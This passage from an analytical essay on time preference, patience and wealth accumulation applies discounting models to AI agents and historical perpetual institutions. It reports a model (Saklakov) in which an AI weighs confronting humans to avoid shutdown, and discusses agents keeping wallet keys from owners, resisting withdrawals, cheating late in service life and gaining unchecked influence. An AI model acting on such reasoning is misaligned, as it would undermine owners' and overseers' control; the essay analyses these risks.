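| 50% | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 75% | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

Fighting is the better choice if the chance of another round is above one in three. It has a cost now but saves the winner from paying for arms in every later round. The students fought far more often when the game could continue, although raising the chance from 50% to 75% made little difference. They made only one choice per game, so they could not build trust. More of them might have settled if they had made repeated choices and the loser could recover.

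When players can choose how much to spend on arms, patience leads them to spend more. In McBride and Skaperdas's model, if a fight destroys half of one round's prize, raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.95 roughly doubles each side's spending on arms. This happens even if they never fight, because each side's share of a peaceful settlement depends on how well it would do in a war.

These results hold only if the two sides cannot make an enforceable agreement to disarm. If the students could have avoided the fee of 30 by agreeing not to arm, settling would have given each of them 50 points a round, and fighting would have been worse however long the game lasted. Patience would then favour peace, because patient players would gain more from building institutions that enforce such agreements.

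A patient side also has more to gain from preventing a rival's rise. Suppose a country receives 70 units of a disputed resource each year but expects a growing neighbour to force it down to 30 in ten years. Fighting now would use up 200 units but guarantee the country its 70 a year forever. At a discount rate of 10%, the 40 units a year saved from the tenth year on are worth about 147 today, so the country should accept its decline. At 2%, they are worth more than 1,600, so it should fight. Fighting is the better choice at any discount rate below about 8.5%. In reality victory is never certain, which makes such a war less attractive.

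Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, applies similar reasoning to an AI that humans might shut down. The AI earns a reward r at every step and has a probability p of being shut down at each one. It can confront the humans at a one-time cost C, after which nobody can stop it. If gamma (γ) is its discount factor, then

value of cooperating = r / (1 − γ(1 − p))

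value of confronting = −C + γr / (1 − γ).

With p at 1% and a gamma of 0.99, cooperating is worth about 50 steps of reward and confronting is worth 99 minus the cost, so the AI would confront the humans if the cost were below about 49 steps of reward. With a gamma of 0.95, the cost would have to be below about two steps. With a gamma of 0.9, the AI wouldn't confront them even at no cost, because confronting them would lose it the first step's reward.

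The effect of impatience therefore depends on when the prize arrives. If it arrives as soon as the agent succeeds, as in the act-or-wait example, a higher discount rate makes the agent act sooner. If the prize is a long future without the risk of shutdown, a higher discount rate makes it worth less to the agent, and can remove the motive to act altogether.

Saklakov's AI is sure to win whenever it acts, so it gains nothing by waiting and should confront the humans at once or never. If its chance of winning started low and grew quickly, it could do better by cooperating at first. Saklakov also argues that peace can't last if the AI loses nothing by fighting, because humans who understood this would shut it down first. Each side would then have a reason to hurry because the other did. An offer like the one Shulman proposes could prevent this by making cooperation worth more to the AI than confrontation.

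### What war does to human patience

Violence may also change how patient people are, and the change can last after the danger has passed. *Violent conflict and behavior* (Voors, Nillesen and colleagues, 2012) studied 35 communities in rural Burundi, where a civil war that began in 1993 killed more than 300,000 people. Attacks had hit 24 of the communities between 1993 and 2003. In 2009, the researchers asked roughly 300 heads of households to choose between 1,000 Burundian francs (about a day's wage) the next day and a larger sum two weeks later. On average, people wanted about 40% more to wait the two weeks.

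People from communities with more deaths from attacks wanted a larger premium for waiting. Each additional 1% of a community's population killed was associated with a premium about 1.2 percentage points higher, after the researchers adjusted for differences in things like land, literacy and ethnic mix. In the worst-hit communities, where about 15% had died, that would add up to 18 points. Households in harder-hit communities also spent less on improving their farms, which suggests that the result wasn't limited to the experiment.

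The evidence is weaker than this might suggest. The unadjusted comparison showed no clear effect on patience, and people who had personally suffered violence were not clearly less patient than their neighbours. Voors and colleagues call the evidence on patience more mixed than their evidence that violence made people more generous to neighbours and more willing to take risks. They used villages' altitude and distance from the capital to help separate the effect of violence from other causes, which roughly doubled the estimate. But this method works only if altitude and distance affect patience only through violence.

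Fear of dying before the payment is an unlikely explanation. The wait was only two weeks, the area had been free of war-related violence for several years, and in an earlier survey victims were no more pessimistic about their safety than other people. Droughts and crop disease had no clear effect on patience. The war may have changed what people wanted, or taught them habits that they kept afterwards, but the data can't separate these explanations.

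An AI agent could also learn to be impatient in one environment and stay impatient in another. If developers trained it in simulated markets where rivals usually took any reward it left for later, it might still take money early when managing an account that nobody threatened. Nobody has tested this in AI agents the way Voors and colleagues tested villagers, but it would be fairly easy. Researchers could train two copies of a model, one with thieves in the simulation and one without, and then offer both the same safe choice between $50 today and $80 in 60 days.

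### Whether competition eventually favours long views

In *Long Views Are Coming*, Hanson forecasts that competition will favour long-term planners. He supports this by tracing how planning has lengthened so far. Predators and prey evolved brains that could plan short stretches of a chase. Human foragers didn't plan much further, but farmers learned to save grain for the winter and seed for the spring. Modern organisations can carry out modest plans over a few years. Each nation, firm or religion has its own reason to learn to plan further ahead, so the change doesn't require them all to cooperate.

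Long-term planners would also have to pay more attention to their rivals. In *Long Views Are Competitive*, Hanson points out that someone who cares only about the next 24 hours doesn't need to work or even eat, and can freely betray their friends, while someone who cares about the next decade has to do their job well and keep their friends. A firm with slightly higher costs than its competitors can probably survive the next year but is less likely to survive for decades. A patient AI agent therefore can't just leave its money invested and wait, because a small disadvantage that hardly matters this year could ruin it over a century.

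Competition has gone on for billions of years, so it is puzzling that long-term planners don't already dominate. Investment returns have long been higher than economic growth, which suggests that an organisation willing to save could buy influence over the future cheaply, yet few seem to do so. High returns don't prove that investors neglect the future, because an organisation that fears confiscation should also demand a high return before investing. Hanson offers three possible explanations in *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*.

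One possibility is that genes still control how much people value the future. Cultures change much faster than genes, but the people who run their institutions would still have the evolved time preference that Rogers derived. AI agents might act on it too if they serve owners who have it.

Hanson's second explanation is that humans are bad at making long-term plans, so successful groups have learned not to trust such plans. Projects that cost over a billion dollars usually run late and over budget, and their costs usually exceed their benefits. If a group saves a large fortune, its managers may also steal from it. Groups have therefore preferred long-term investments that are harder to steal or mismanage, such as having children and winning converts. AI agents might plan better than people, but many agents in the business simulations failed to follow their own plans for even a few days.

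The third explanation, which Hanson favours, is that cultures are still learning. They have found ways to promote long-term results in a few areas, such as teaching a religion to the young, but no general method. AI agents could speed up this learning by testing many plans in simulations. Unless the simulations were very accurate, though, they would still have to wait fifty years to find out whether a fifty-year plan works.

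If a successful long-term planner starts with 1% of the world's resources and its share grows by 1% a year relative to everyone else's, it will need about 460 years to reach half. Hanson's argument therefore applies over centuries, whereas the pressures of retraining, races and quarterly results act within months or years. Both can be right, but the short-term pressures come first, because a firm that runs out of money this year will lose to its rivals even if it has a better long-term plan.

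Competition might also favour agents that plan far ahead but care little about exactly what their successors want. An agent that insists on passing on its goal unchanged has to check every new version of itself carefully, and may refuse to make copies it can't control. A less particular agent could experiment more freely and spread faster. Similarly, some empires lost control of colonies that became powerful and kept much of the parent country's culture. The agents that eventually dominate could therefore be very patient about gaining influence, but no longer have their original goals. But an agent with a fixed goal could copy its rivals' methods for as long as necessary and pursue the goal later, if it could keep the goal intact without putting itself at much of a disadvantage.

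At present, selection among AI models mostly favours quick results, because developers and customers choose the next model by what the last one did within a year or two. They don't count investments that would have succeeded after twenty years. With a median service life of sixteen months, a century would allow about 75 generations of models, compared with about four human generations. These extra generations won't favour long-term planning unless somebody keeps records of such investments and uses the records to decide which models to build on.

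## When a patient agent's wealth would overtake its principal's

If an AI agent could own money, patience alone could eventually make it richer than the person it works for, but under ordinary assumptions this would take more than a century. Suppose the agent starts with $10,000 and its principal with $990,000, both earn the same return on their investments and no wages, and the agent spends a smaller share of its money each year. The time it takes to overtake the principal then depends only on how fast each fortune grows. But in 2026, AI agents can't legally own anything, so the money they manage belongs to someone who may want to spend it.

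### The saving rule

Three numbers determine how fast a saver's wealth grows. The return, r, is what investments earn each year after inflation, and ρ (rho) is the saver's discount rate. The third, η (eta), is the percentage by which an extra dollar of spending becomes less useful when spending rises by 1%. For an AI agent, "spending" means using up money to pursue its goal, for example by making widgets.

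A dollar saved for a year earns r, but the saver discounts the result by ρ, so waiting gains r − ρ. If the saver will be spending more next year, though, an extra dollar will be less useful then. When spending grows at a rate g, this loss is ηg. The saver should keep moving money into the future until the gain and the loss are equal, so ηg = r − ρ, or

growth = (r − ρ)/η.

Economists call this the Keynes–Ramsey rule. It gives the growth rate of spending. Without wages, all spending comes out of wealth, so wealth has to grow at the same rate.

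Take η = 1 and r = 5%. The economist Brian Albrecht suggests that savers need a return of 3% to 5% a year to make up for waiting, in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), so 4% is a reasonable ρ for the principal. Assume 0.5% for the patient agent. The agent's wealth then grows by 4.5% a year and the principal's by 1%, a difference of 3.5 points. The principal starts with 99 times as much, so the agent catches up after

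ln(99) / 0.035 = 131 years.

Each would then have about $3.7 million. The principal would be long dead, so the agent would be competing with a family that saves the same way in every generation. After another 131 years, the agent would have 99% of their combined wealth. In models of this kind, the most patient saver eventually owns nearly all the capital.

An agent that began with 10% of the combined wealth would catch up with its principal after 63 years. One that began with 0.1%, a hundredth of that share, would take 197 years, only about three times as long.

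### How the date depends on the assumptions

The table changes one or two assumptions at a time. The agent always starts with 1% of the combined wealth.

| Case | Agent's growth per year | Principal's growth per year | Years until the agent has half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main case | 4.5% | 1% | 131 |
| η = 2 for both | 2.25% | 0.5% | 263 |
| Return of 50%, both follow the saving rule | 49.5% | 46% | 131 |
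| Return of 50%, fixed saving rates of 90% and 20% | 45% | 10% | 13 |
| Principal discounts at 33% | 4.5% | −28% | 14 |
| Agent has a 10% yearly risk of losing its assets | −5.5% | 1% | never |

Higher returns don't change when the agent overtakes the principal if both follow the saving rule, because both fortunes grow faster by the same amount. But the rule then requires the principal to save a much larger share of their income. With η = 1, a saver spends a fraction ρ of their wealth each year, whatever the return. At a return of 5%, the principal earns $49,500 a year and spends $39,600, a saving rate of 20%. At a return of 50%, the principal would earn $495,000 and still spend only $39,600 in the first year, a saving rate of 92%.

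Many people whose income rose tenfold would spend more than that. If the principal kept saving 20% of income and the agent 90%, the gap between their growth rates would be 35 percentage points instead of 3.5, and the agent would catch up in about 13 years. Real owners would probably fall somewhere in between, so the effect of an AI boom on the catch-up time depends heavily on how much of their gains people save.

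When η is high, extra spending loses its value quickly, so both savers have less reason to postpone it and the difference in their discount rates matters less. The widget agent described earlier values the millionth widget as much as the first, so its η is 0 and the formula gives no finite answer. It would reinvest everything as long as the return exceeded its discount rate, so its wealth would grow by the full 5% a year and catch up after 115 years.

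A principal with a discount rate of 33%, the corrected average from experiments, would spend most of the fortune within a few years. The agent's wealth would overtake the principal's after 14 years, mainly because the principal had become poor. This rate could describe a particular owner, but it poorly describes wealthy families as a group, since people who behaved this way would not stay wealthy.

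The risk of losing its assets can reverse this result. If the agent has a 10% chance each year of losing everything, its total discount rate rises to 10.5%. It then spends 10.5% of its wealth each year while earning 5%, so its wealth shrinks even if the loss never happens. If it ignored the risk and kept saving 90% of its income, its chance of still having the money after 131 years would be about two in a million.

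The agent loses its advantage once this hazard exceeds 3.5% a year. That is lower than the 5.2% in the earlier example, where one company held every copy of the stored weights. A danger that threatened both fortunes equally, such as a war, would not change the difference in growth.

### Wages and full automation

A fixed wage delays the crossing but doesn't prevent it. If the family adds $10,000 of saved wages to its fortune every year, the agent takes 148 years to overtake it instead of 131. If that amount grows by 2% a year, the agent takes about 184 years. Wages that grew as fast as the agent's fortune could prevent the crossing.

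In the past, wages roughly kept pace with capital. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that he was wrong about the past. Extra machines are of little use without workers to run them, so as the rich accumulated capital, its return fell and wages rose.

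They expect full automation to remove this brake. If robots and AI can do all the work, additional machines stay useful without additional workers, and nearly all income goes to the owners of capital. Even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return, income inequality might settle at a Gini coefficient of about 0.95, where 0 means equal incomes and 1 means that one person gets all the income. The highest coefficient on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Differences in saving would increase income inequality further.

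Until now, a family that wasted its fortune could rebuild it by working and saving. Trammell and Patel think that after full automation such a family could hardly ever recover. In the example, a few extravagant years could therefore make the agent's wealth overtake the principal's decades sooner, and the principal would have no salary to help delay this.

Albrecht accepts that AI could raise capital's share of income, perhaps to 70% or 80%, but doubts that it would approach 100%. That would require either machines that replace workers perfectly in every task or capital that grows without limit. For capital to keep growing, each new machine must earn enough to cover its loss of value and the saver's reward for waiting, however many machines already exist. Fast progress makes this harder because last year's machines become obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year and savers want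 3% for waiting, each new machine has to earn 33% of its value a year. A shortage of land or energy could stop growth well before that point.

This is a good reason to doubt that wages will disappear, but a weaker reason to expect the principal to keep their share of the capital. If accumulation drives the return down from 5% to 2%, the saving rule implies that the agent's wealth still grows by 1.5% a year, while the principal's shrinks by 2%. The difference between their growth rates is 3.5 percentage points, as before. A very patient agent would also keep investing after human savers had stopped, because it would accept a return of 0.5%, while they want 3% or more.

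The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz also replied, in *Dos Capital*. He considers the conclusion about inequality obvious given the assumptions, but thinks the essay overlooks the main problem. It assumes that humans still own capital, that they can still make sensible decisions when AIs are far more capable, and that someone keeps enforcing property rights over fortunes of any size. If AIs may own capital, he expects them to end up with all of it, because AIs that someone had directed to seek the best returns would get them. In a comment on the essay, the researcher Jan Kulveit similarly predicts that the human share of capital would fall to roughly zero, partly because AIs would be better informed about new kinds of investment.

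Mowshowitz also criticises Albrecht for asking how easily capital can replace labour in a scenario where it has already done so. But Albrecht is mostly concerned with the decades before that point, when wages still matter, so they disagree partly about which period to discuss. A 131-year race could easily span both periods, and a family might be able to rely on wages only for the first few decades.

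### Returns, risk and taxes

The comparison so far assumes that the agent and the principal earn the same return, which favours the agent. Large fortunes often earn more than small ones, because their owners can pay for better advice and buy into companies closed to ordinary investors. Trammell and Patel report that private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%. If the principal earned 8.5% while the agent earned 5%, the agent would never catch up.

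The agent might instead be the better investor. If it earned an extra two percentage points a year, its wealth would overtake the principal's sooner, after about 84 years. But the principal could probably hire the same model, or a newer one, to manage its own, larger fortune. Trammell and Patel expect that everyone with the same budget will eventually get equally good advice from AI, which would leave the richer party ahead.

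Attitudes to risk can matter as much as patience. The Kelly rule gives the stake that maximises the average logarithm of an investor's wealth. Suppose an investor can repeatedly make a bet with a 60% chance of winning an amount equal to the stake and a 40% chance of losing the stake. If they follow the Kelly rule, they stake 20% of their wealth each time, and it typically grows by about 2% per bet. Staking 5% lowers this to 0.9%. Staking 40% makes their wealth shrink slightly in the long run, even though every bet is favourable.

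Staking everything gives the highest average wealth, but nearly all of that average comes from a tiny chance of an enormous fortune. The chance of winning ten such bets in a row is 0.6%. The widget agent would still make these bets because it cares about the average number of widgets, so it could almost certainly go bankrupt even if it were perfectly patient. In the standard model, a saver with an η of 1 follows the Kelly rule, and one with an η of 2 stakes about half as much.

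Trammell and Patel point out that if everyone saves at the same rate and can make the same investments, the people who invest roughly by the Kelly rule will almost certainly end up owning nearly everything. They advise anyone who starts far behind and wants a large share to take more risk than Kelly investors do, but warn that such a person will probably go bankrupt. An agent with 1% of the wealth can likewise either wait for more than a century or gamble and most likely lose its money.

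A tax at the same rate for everyone doesn't change when the agent overtakes the principal. If a government takes 30% of investment income, the return drops from 5% to 3.5%. The agent's wealth then grows by 3% a year and the principal's shrinks by 0.5%, so the agent still catches up after 131 years. Trammell and Patel favour a tax on capital that rises with wealth. At first, such a tax would help the agent catch up, because the principal is so much richer. If it took an extra 1% a year from the principal's fortune alone, the agent would catch up after 102 years. The tax would slow the agent only once the agent was rich, and the agent might avoid it even then if it could divide its money among many copies.

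A spending requirement works better against a patient saver. American charitable foundations generally have to spend at least 5% of their assets each year. If the agent and the principal both had to do the same, each would spend 5% of its wealth in the main case, and the agent would not gain on the principal. Trammell and Patel expect a 5% minimum to have little effect when returns are many times higher. This is true if saving rates are fixed, since at a return of 50%, an agent that saves 90% of its income already spends 5% of its wealth. But if both follow the saving rule, the minimum would still stop the agent from gaining on the principal.

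Any such rule has to distinguish spending from investment, but an agent that bought more computers to pursue its goal could describe the purchase as either. Mowshowitz doubts that the distinction can be made in an economy run by AIs, and thinks a strict minimum would cause enormous waste.

### What an AI agent can own

All of this assumes the agent keeps what it earns. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that no AI system has legal personhood as of November 2026, so responsibility for what an AI does falls on people or companies. A tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was in effect a separate legal entity.

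Some American states have explicitly ruled out AI personhood. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* counts bills on AI consciousness or personhood in twelve states, of which Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have passed theirs. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) criticises such laws as premature. A bill introduced in Ohio would go further and prohibit AI systems from owning property or holding a leading position in a business, according to Strohacker's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025). A clause quoted in *Ohio House Bill 469* would assign an AI system's assets to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it.

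Ordinary property law may lead to much the same result without a special statute. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) argues that what an AI system produces should belong to its owner if the system can be traced to that owner, under a doctrine called accession. His example is a program that writes, sells and distributes a newsletter by itself. If the record of who owned the program disappeared, it could go on collecting payments and paying its bills. Fagan would give ownership of an untraceable program running in the cloud to the first person who gains access to it and takes control. If nobody found this worth the trouble, he would have governments or charities offer a reward.

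*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) considers an ownerless agent that raises enough money to pay for its own servers and so could run indefinitely. This agent is the closest thing to the saver in the worked example, since it has no owner to withdraw its savings. Under Fagan's rule, though, more people would try to capture the agent as it grew richer, so its hazard would rise. A yearly hazard above 3.5% would cancel its advantage.

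An AI agent might also hold property through a company. John Nay, who runs Norm Ai, argued in 2023 that the law in several states did not clearly prevent an AI agent from operating a company with no human in charge. Government Technology reported that Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, said AI agents could be used to raise money or buy companies but probably couldn't start an ordinary limited liability company because the process involves too many human steps.

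In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) propose a new kind of company, the "artificial intelligence company" or AIC, which an AI agent would manage. An AIC could own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name, but it could not engage in banking. It would have a single owner, who would have to provide enough capital and would generally not be liable for its debts.

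The Delaware House of Representatives' draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would give the owner nearly all the power that matters for patience. The owner could take money out as long as the company kept adequate capital, change the agent's abilities and training, or close the company at any time and keep whatever remained after paying its debts. An AIC without an owner would have to dissolve, and one AIC couldn't own another, which rules out the simplest way for an agent to end up owning itself.

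The bill would let an AIC last forever, but the trial programme would end after 30 months. In that time, a growth advantage of 3.5 percentage points a year adds up to only about 9%. Legislators had not yet introduced the bill as of 19 November, according to Quinn's *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (2026). In October, the chairman of the US House Oversight Committee had asked the governor for documents about the plan, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

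A trust could protect the money from an impatient principal better than a company could. In a trust, a trustee holds property for the benefit of others. An AI agent that can't own property can't be the trustee, but a human trustee could use one to choose investments. The trust's terms could prevent the beneficiaries from spending the money quickly, and those terms, rather than the agent's discount rate, would determine how long the money stayed invested.

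### What agents with wallets can do

Agents can already move money without owning it. Hoppe (2026), in *Are Contracts Made by AI Agents Legally Enforceable?*, describes the problem that AI agents can make payments from "agentic wallets", the digital wallets they operate, without being legally responsible for those payments. An agent needs a password or key to use such a wallet, but it doesn't need a legal identity. If it had the only copy of the key, it could in practice keep the money from its legal owner.

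Most principals have good reason to avoid this. *How to Count AIs* (2026) predicts that principals will learn how far they can trust their agents and will not want to give them unlimited access to bank accounts and wallets. It proposes that agents operate through "A-corps", companies that humans own. So far, the danger with agents that have run real shops has been that they lose the money rather than hoard it, which supports this caution.

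If the principal owns the capital and can withdraw it, the principal's patience determines how much is spent. Suppose the $10,000 the agent manages is part of the principal's total of $1 million. The principal spends 4% of the total each year, so it grows by 1%, however patient the agent is. The agent can raise the growth rate by finding better investments. It can also recommend spending less, but the principal doesn't have to follow that advice.

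### Influence without ownership

An agent could still control a growing share of the principal's wealth. Suppose the principal spends only from the other $990,000. The agent's account grows by the full 5% a year while the family's total wealth grows by 1%, so the account holds half of that wealth after about 98 years. This is sooner than the 131 years it would take an agent that owned its money, because nobody spends from the account. The arrangement doesn't change the family's total wealth, but the agent now makes the investment decisions for half of it.

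The agent controls the money only as long as the principal permits. Even after a century of growth, the principal can withdraw it all at once, unless the agent resists or the terms of a trust prevent it. The principal could also watch the account more closely as it grows, when the agent has more to lose.

Agents may gain more influence when principals stop checking what they do. Fagan expects some owners to hand over even the general supervision of a business to machines. Suppose that by default the agent spends 0.5% of the account each year on its principal's behalf and reinvests the rest. The principal prefers to spend 4%, but does so only in years when they review the account. If they review it every other year, average spending is 2.25% and the account grows by 2.75% a year. If they review it one year in ten, it grows by 4.15% a year, nearly as fast as if the agent owned it, even though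 the principal still prefers to spend 4%.

In *The Rights Monster* (2026), the neuroscientist Erik Hoel and the physicist Anthony Aguirre warn that humans could also lose control through changes in the law. They argue that granting AI almost any rights, including by allowing companies that only machines run, would gradually lead to human disempowerment. They want humans to control AI systems and to be able to read the systems' decisions in court. Their proposals would help with the inattentive owner only if somebody read the decisions.

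An agent can also build up influence through its reputation, even if it owns no property. Legal Theory Blog's *Kaal on Legal Rights for Intelligent Agents* (2026) presents law professor Wulf Kaal's argument that an agent with a good record has something to lose, which can discourage misconduct. A good record can also make the agent better off accepting a temporary pause than resisting one, if it keeps that record and enough of what it wants can wait. The prospect of an indefinite pause weakens this incentive and can reverse it.

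Suppose a good record is worth $100 a month to an agent, and cheating a customer would bring it $1,000 once but ruin the record. Ignoring discounting, honesty is worth more if the agent expects to use the record for more than ten months. A model with a service life of sixteen months would have reason to behave well for the first six and to cheat after that, unless its successor inherited the record and shared its goal. Reputation could therefore keep an agent honest only if the agent was patient and expected itself, or at least its goal, to last.

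An agent with a trusted record might also receive votes. Some blockchain organisations let members vote with digital tokens or delegate their votes to someone else. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) warns that if AI agents gathered enough tokens or delegated votes, decisions might reflect the preferences of the few companies that operate the models. Limiting the agents' votes would require a reliable way to tell agents from humans, which no current standard guarantees. Members could usually take back delegated votes, but if an agent had held them for years without complaint, few members might object when it voted to save the organisation's money instead of paying it out.

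## What perpetual institutions and family fortunes show

Churches, trusts and companies can outlive any human owner, so their history is a test of whether an owner that never dies ends up with most of the wealth. In the worked example, the patient agent's fortune grew by 4.5% a year and overtook its principal's after 131 years. Many institutions have lasted longer than that without coming close to owning everything. The same account works for all of them:

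growth = return − spending − fees − taxes − seizure.

Each term is a percentage of the owner's wealth per year, with the return measured after inflation. New gifts count as extra growth. A rare loss can be converted to a yearly rate. For example, losing half of everything once a century slows the growth of an owner's wealth by about 0.7 percentage points a year. Losing everything can't be converted this way, because no earlier growth can make up for it.

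### The medieval Church

The Church owned very little land in the early fourth century. The historian Ian Wood writes in *Churches, Clergy, and Their Endowments in the Early Middle Ages* that by 700 it may have owned a third of the farmland in western Europe, though he warns that any such figure is a guess. *Property* (Hicklin, Patzold and colleagues, 2025) explains this wealth by two legal principles. People could give a church as much as they liked, whatever their heirs thought, and a church could give up land only in exchange for something of equal value. Churchmen called anyone who broke the second rule a "murderer of the poor", because the land was supposed to support people in need. Around 580, the bishop and historian Gregory of Tours described a Frankish king complaining that the churches had all his riches.

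Even so, the Church gained on other landowners slowly. If it had 1% of the land in about 310 and a third in 700, its holdings grew roughly 1% a year faster than everyone else's. Much of that growth came from gifts, so the Church's own saving must have contributed less than 1% a year. The patient agent gained on its principal by 3.5 percentage points a year without gifts.

At that rate, the Church would have owned well over 90% of the land by 1050, but it owned much less. The historian David Herlihy estimated its share in the eleventh century from charters, which often identified a piece of land by naming the owners of the land next to it. Churches made up a fifth of these neighbours in Italy and almost 40% in northern France. The method may overstate the Church's share, since churches preserved many of the charters and probably liked to acquire land next to their own. Herlihy also disagreed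 with earlier scholars about when the Church was wealthiest. Even so, on either figure, the Church's share had stopped growing long before it owned most of the land.

Despite the ban on selling its land, the Church lost control of much of it. The Church still formally owned this land, but other people collected much of the income. Churches could lease land or lend it for a limited time, and from the eighth century some holders owed the king military service for church land and paid the church a fifth of the land's income. By the eleventh century, as Hicklin and colleagues describe, bishops and abbots were complaining that laypeople held too much church property. In 1059, a council under Pope Nicholas II threatened to excommunicate anyone who did not return what they held unlawfully.

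Rulers also began to limit new gifts, partly because the Church was immortal. In feudal England, a lord received payments when a tenant died and the heir took over, and he controlled the land while the heir was a child. An abbey never died or had an heir, so a tenant who gave it land permanently deprived the lord of this income. Lawyers called such ownership mortmain, or "dead hand". Edward I banned such gifts in 1279, although he and later kings sold exemptions.

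Henry VIII then closed all of England's roughly 800 monasteries between 1536 and 1540 and took their property. The Crown sold much of the land to people who then had a strong interest in keeping it. Some of the monasteries had been accumulating wealth for more than five centuries. Even a 0.2% chance of seizure each year would give a monastery only about a one-in-three chance of lasting that long. The actual risk changed over time, depending on whether a king needed money and had the power to take it, and richer monasteries were more attractive targets.

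### Thellusson's will

Peter Thellusson, one of the richest merchant bankers in England, died in 1797 and left about £600,000 in trust. His trustees were to reinvest all the income in land until the last of his sons, grandsons and other male-line descendants alive at his death had died. The money would then go to the eldest male descendant of each of his three sons. Nobody alive in 1797 could receive any of it, although he had separately left his widow and children enough to live on. The will caused alarm, according to the Scottish Law Commission. In one calculation from the court case, the fund would grow to more than £19 million after 70 years at 5% interest.

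Thellusson had kept within the existing law. English courts already let someone postpone deciding who would own a property for no more than 21 years after the death of some person alive when the arrangement began. Lord Loughborough, the judge who upheld the will in 1799, found it unkind but said he could not make a new rule as a judge. He then introduced one in Parliament, which passed it in 1800 by 50 votes to 3.

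The Accumulations Act let income build up for only one of a few periods, such as the giver's lifetime or 21 years after the giver's death. At 5% a year, money grows to 2.8 times its original value in 21 years and 30 times in 70, so the Act removed most of the benefit of patience. Loughborough told the Lords that several lawyers already had instructions to draft similar wills. Another supporter feared that one person could own enough to endanger the state. According to the official notes to the *Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009*, people worried that such fortunes might threaten the nation's economic independence or even the power of the Crown.

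They were concerned partly about political influence. Land brought social standing, and a rich man could buy a seat in the House of Commons, as Thellusson's eldest son had done in 1795. Landowners could imagine many other bankers following the Thellussons into Parliament and the peerage.

None of this happened, even though the Act did not apply to Thellusson's own will. His relatives sued within nine months of his death, and the trust spent six decades in the Court of Chancery, which supervised its administration and issued more than 950 orders. In 1831, the Lord Chancellor, Lord Brougham, joked that Chancery had made the accumulation "harmless enough to the state". When the trust ended in the late 1850s, it held little more than £500,000, slightly less than it had started with.

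Legal fees, the usual explanation, account for only part of the shortfall. Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, puts the total cost of law and management up to 1833 at £178,827, or about £5,000 a year. That is 0.8% of the original fund. Brougham put the estate's income at nearly £20,000 a year when Thellusson died, a return of only 3.3%. Costs should have left about £15,000 a year to reinvest, which would have added half a million pounds by 1831 even without compounding. Yet Brougham said the fund was then worth less than £500,000.

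Some of the missing money may have been lost on bad land purchases, because farm prices fell after the Napoleonic Wars. One MP said that the trustees had bought estates to suit the family and that much of the spending had gone to people with an interest in the trust. There is little sign of outright theft. According to Hansard, Lord Wharncliffe told the Lords that a committee had heard no evidence that the trustees had abused their powers, and that Chancery had approved everything they spent.

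A Scottish court also objected to such an arrangement in 1752. It struck down a plan to reinvest a landowner's rents for 60 years, because the plan would eventually make his descendants rich while "the heirs in the mean time starve". In France, Daunton (2021) explains, the Civil Code of 1804 let a parent with one child leave only half of their property to whomever they chose, a parent with two children a third, and a parent with three a quarter. The Code divided the rest equally among the children, partly to stop dynasties from concentrating wealth.

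Many governments have since dropped their limits on long accumulation. Manitoba abolished them in 1983, and Jersey and Guernsey did so in the 2000s. England ended its limit for private trusts in 2009 but kept a rule that generally requires ownership to be settled within 125 years, six years less than the patient agent needs to catch up with its principal. Scotland will also abolish its limit once part of a 2024 law takes effect, according to *Thellusson v Woodford*, an encyclopedia article on the case. South Africa never had such rules, and the Scottish Law Commission saw no sign that the country had been harmed as a result. The fear may have been exaggerated, or it may just be that few people with large fortunes want to do what Thellusson did.

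### Franklin's gifts

Benjamin Franklin's two trusts are the closest historical match to the patient agent, because for most of two centuries nobody was supposed to spend the money. When he died in 1790, he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia. The cities were to lend it at 5% interest to young married craftsmen who had finished an apprenticeship. He expected each fund to grow to £131,000 in a century, when the city would spend £100,000 of it on public works. He expected the remaining £31,000 to grow to £4,061,000 in a second century, when it would be divided between the city and the state.

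Franklin's arithmetic was right, but both funds fell short of his projections. The table uses figures from the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *The Franklin Foundation vs. Attorney General & others* (1960), Philanthropy Roundtable's *What “Miracle of Compound Interest”?* and Woltman's *Benjamin Franklin’s ‘Penny Saved’ Means Training Dollars for 2 Cities* (1990). Each fund restarts with a lower balance after paying for public works.

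| Fund and period | At the start | At the end | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, 1791–1891 | $4,444 | $391,000 | 4.6% |
| Boston, 1894–1959 | $102,000 | $1.58 million | 4.3% |
| Boston, 1959–1990 | $1.58 million | $4.5 million | 3.4% |
| Philadelphia, 1791–1907 | $4,444 | $172,000 | 3.2% |
| Philadelphia, 1907–1990 | $39,000 | $2 million | 4.8% |

In its first century, the Boston fund grew as the theory of patient saving predicts. It increased nearly 90-fold, and most of that growth was real, because prices in 1891 were close to their level a century earlier. Its annual return was only 0.4 percentage points below 5%, but that shortfall left it with a third less than Franklin had forecast.

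The second century was much worse than it looks in the table, because prices rose about fifteenfold. After inflation, the Boston fund grew by only about 1% a year between 1894 and 1990. It lost roughly a third of its purchasing power between 1959 and 1990. Some of that loss may have been deliberate, because the court had suggested that the managers find a charitable use for the income. The two funds were worth a combined $6.5 million in 1991, compared with the $36 million Franklin had forecast (Yenawine, 1995, *Benjamin Franklin's legacy of virtue*).

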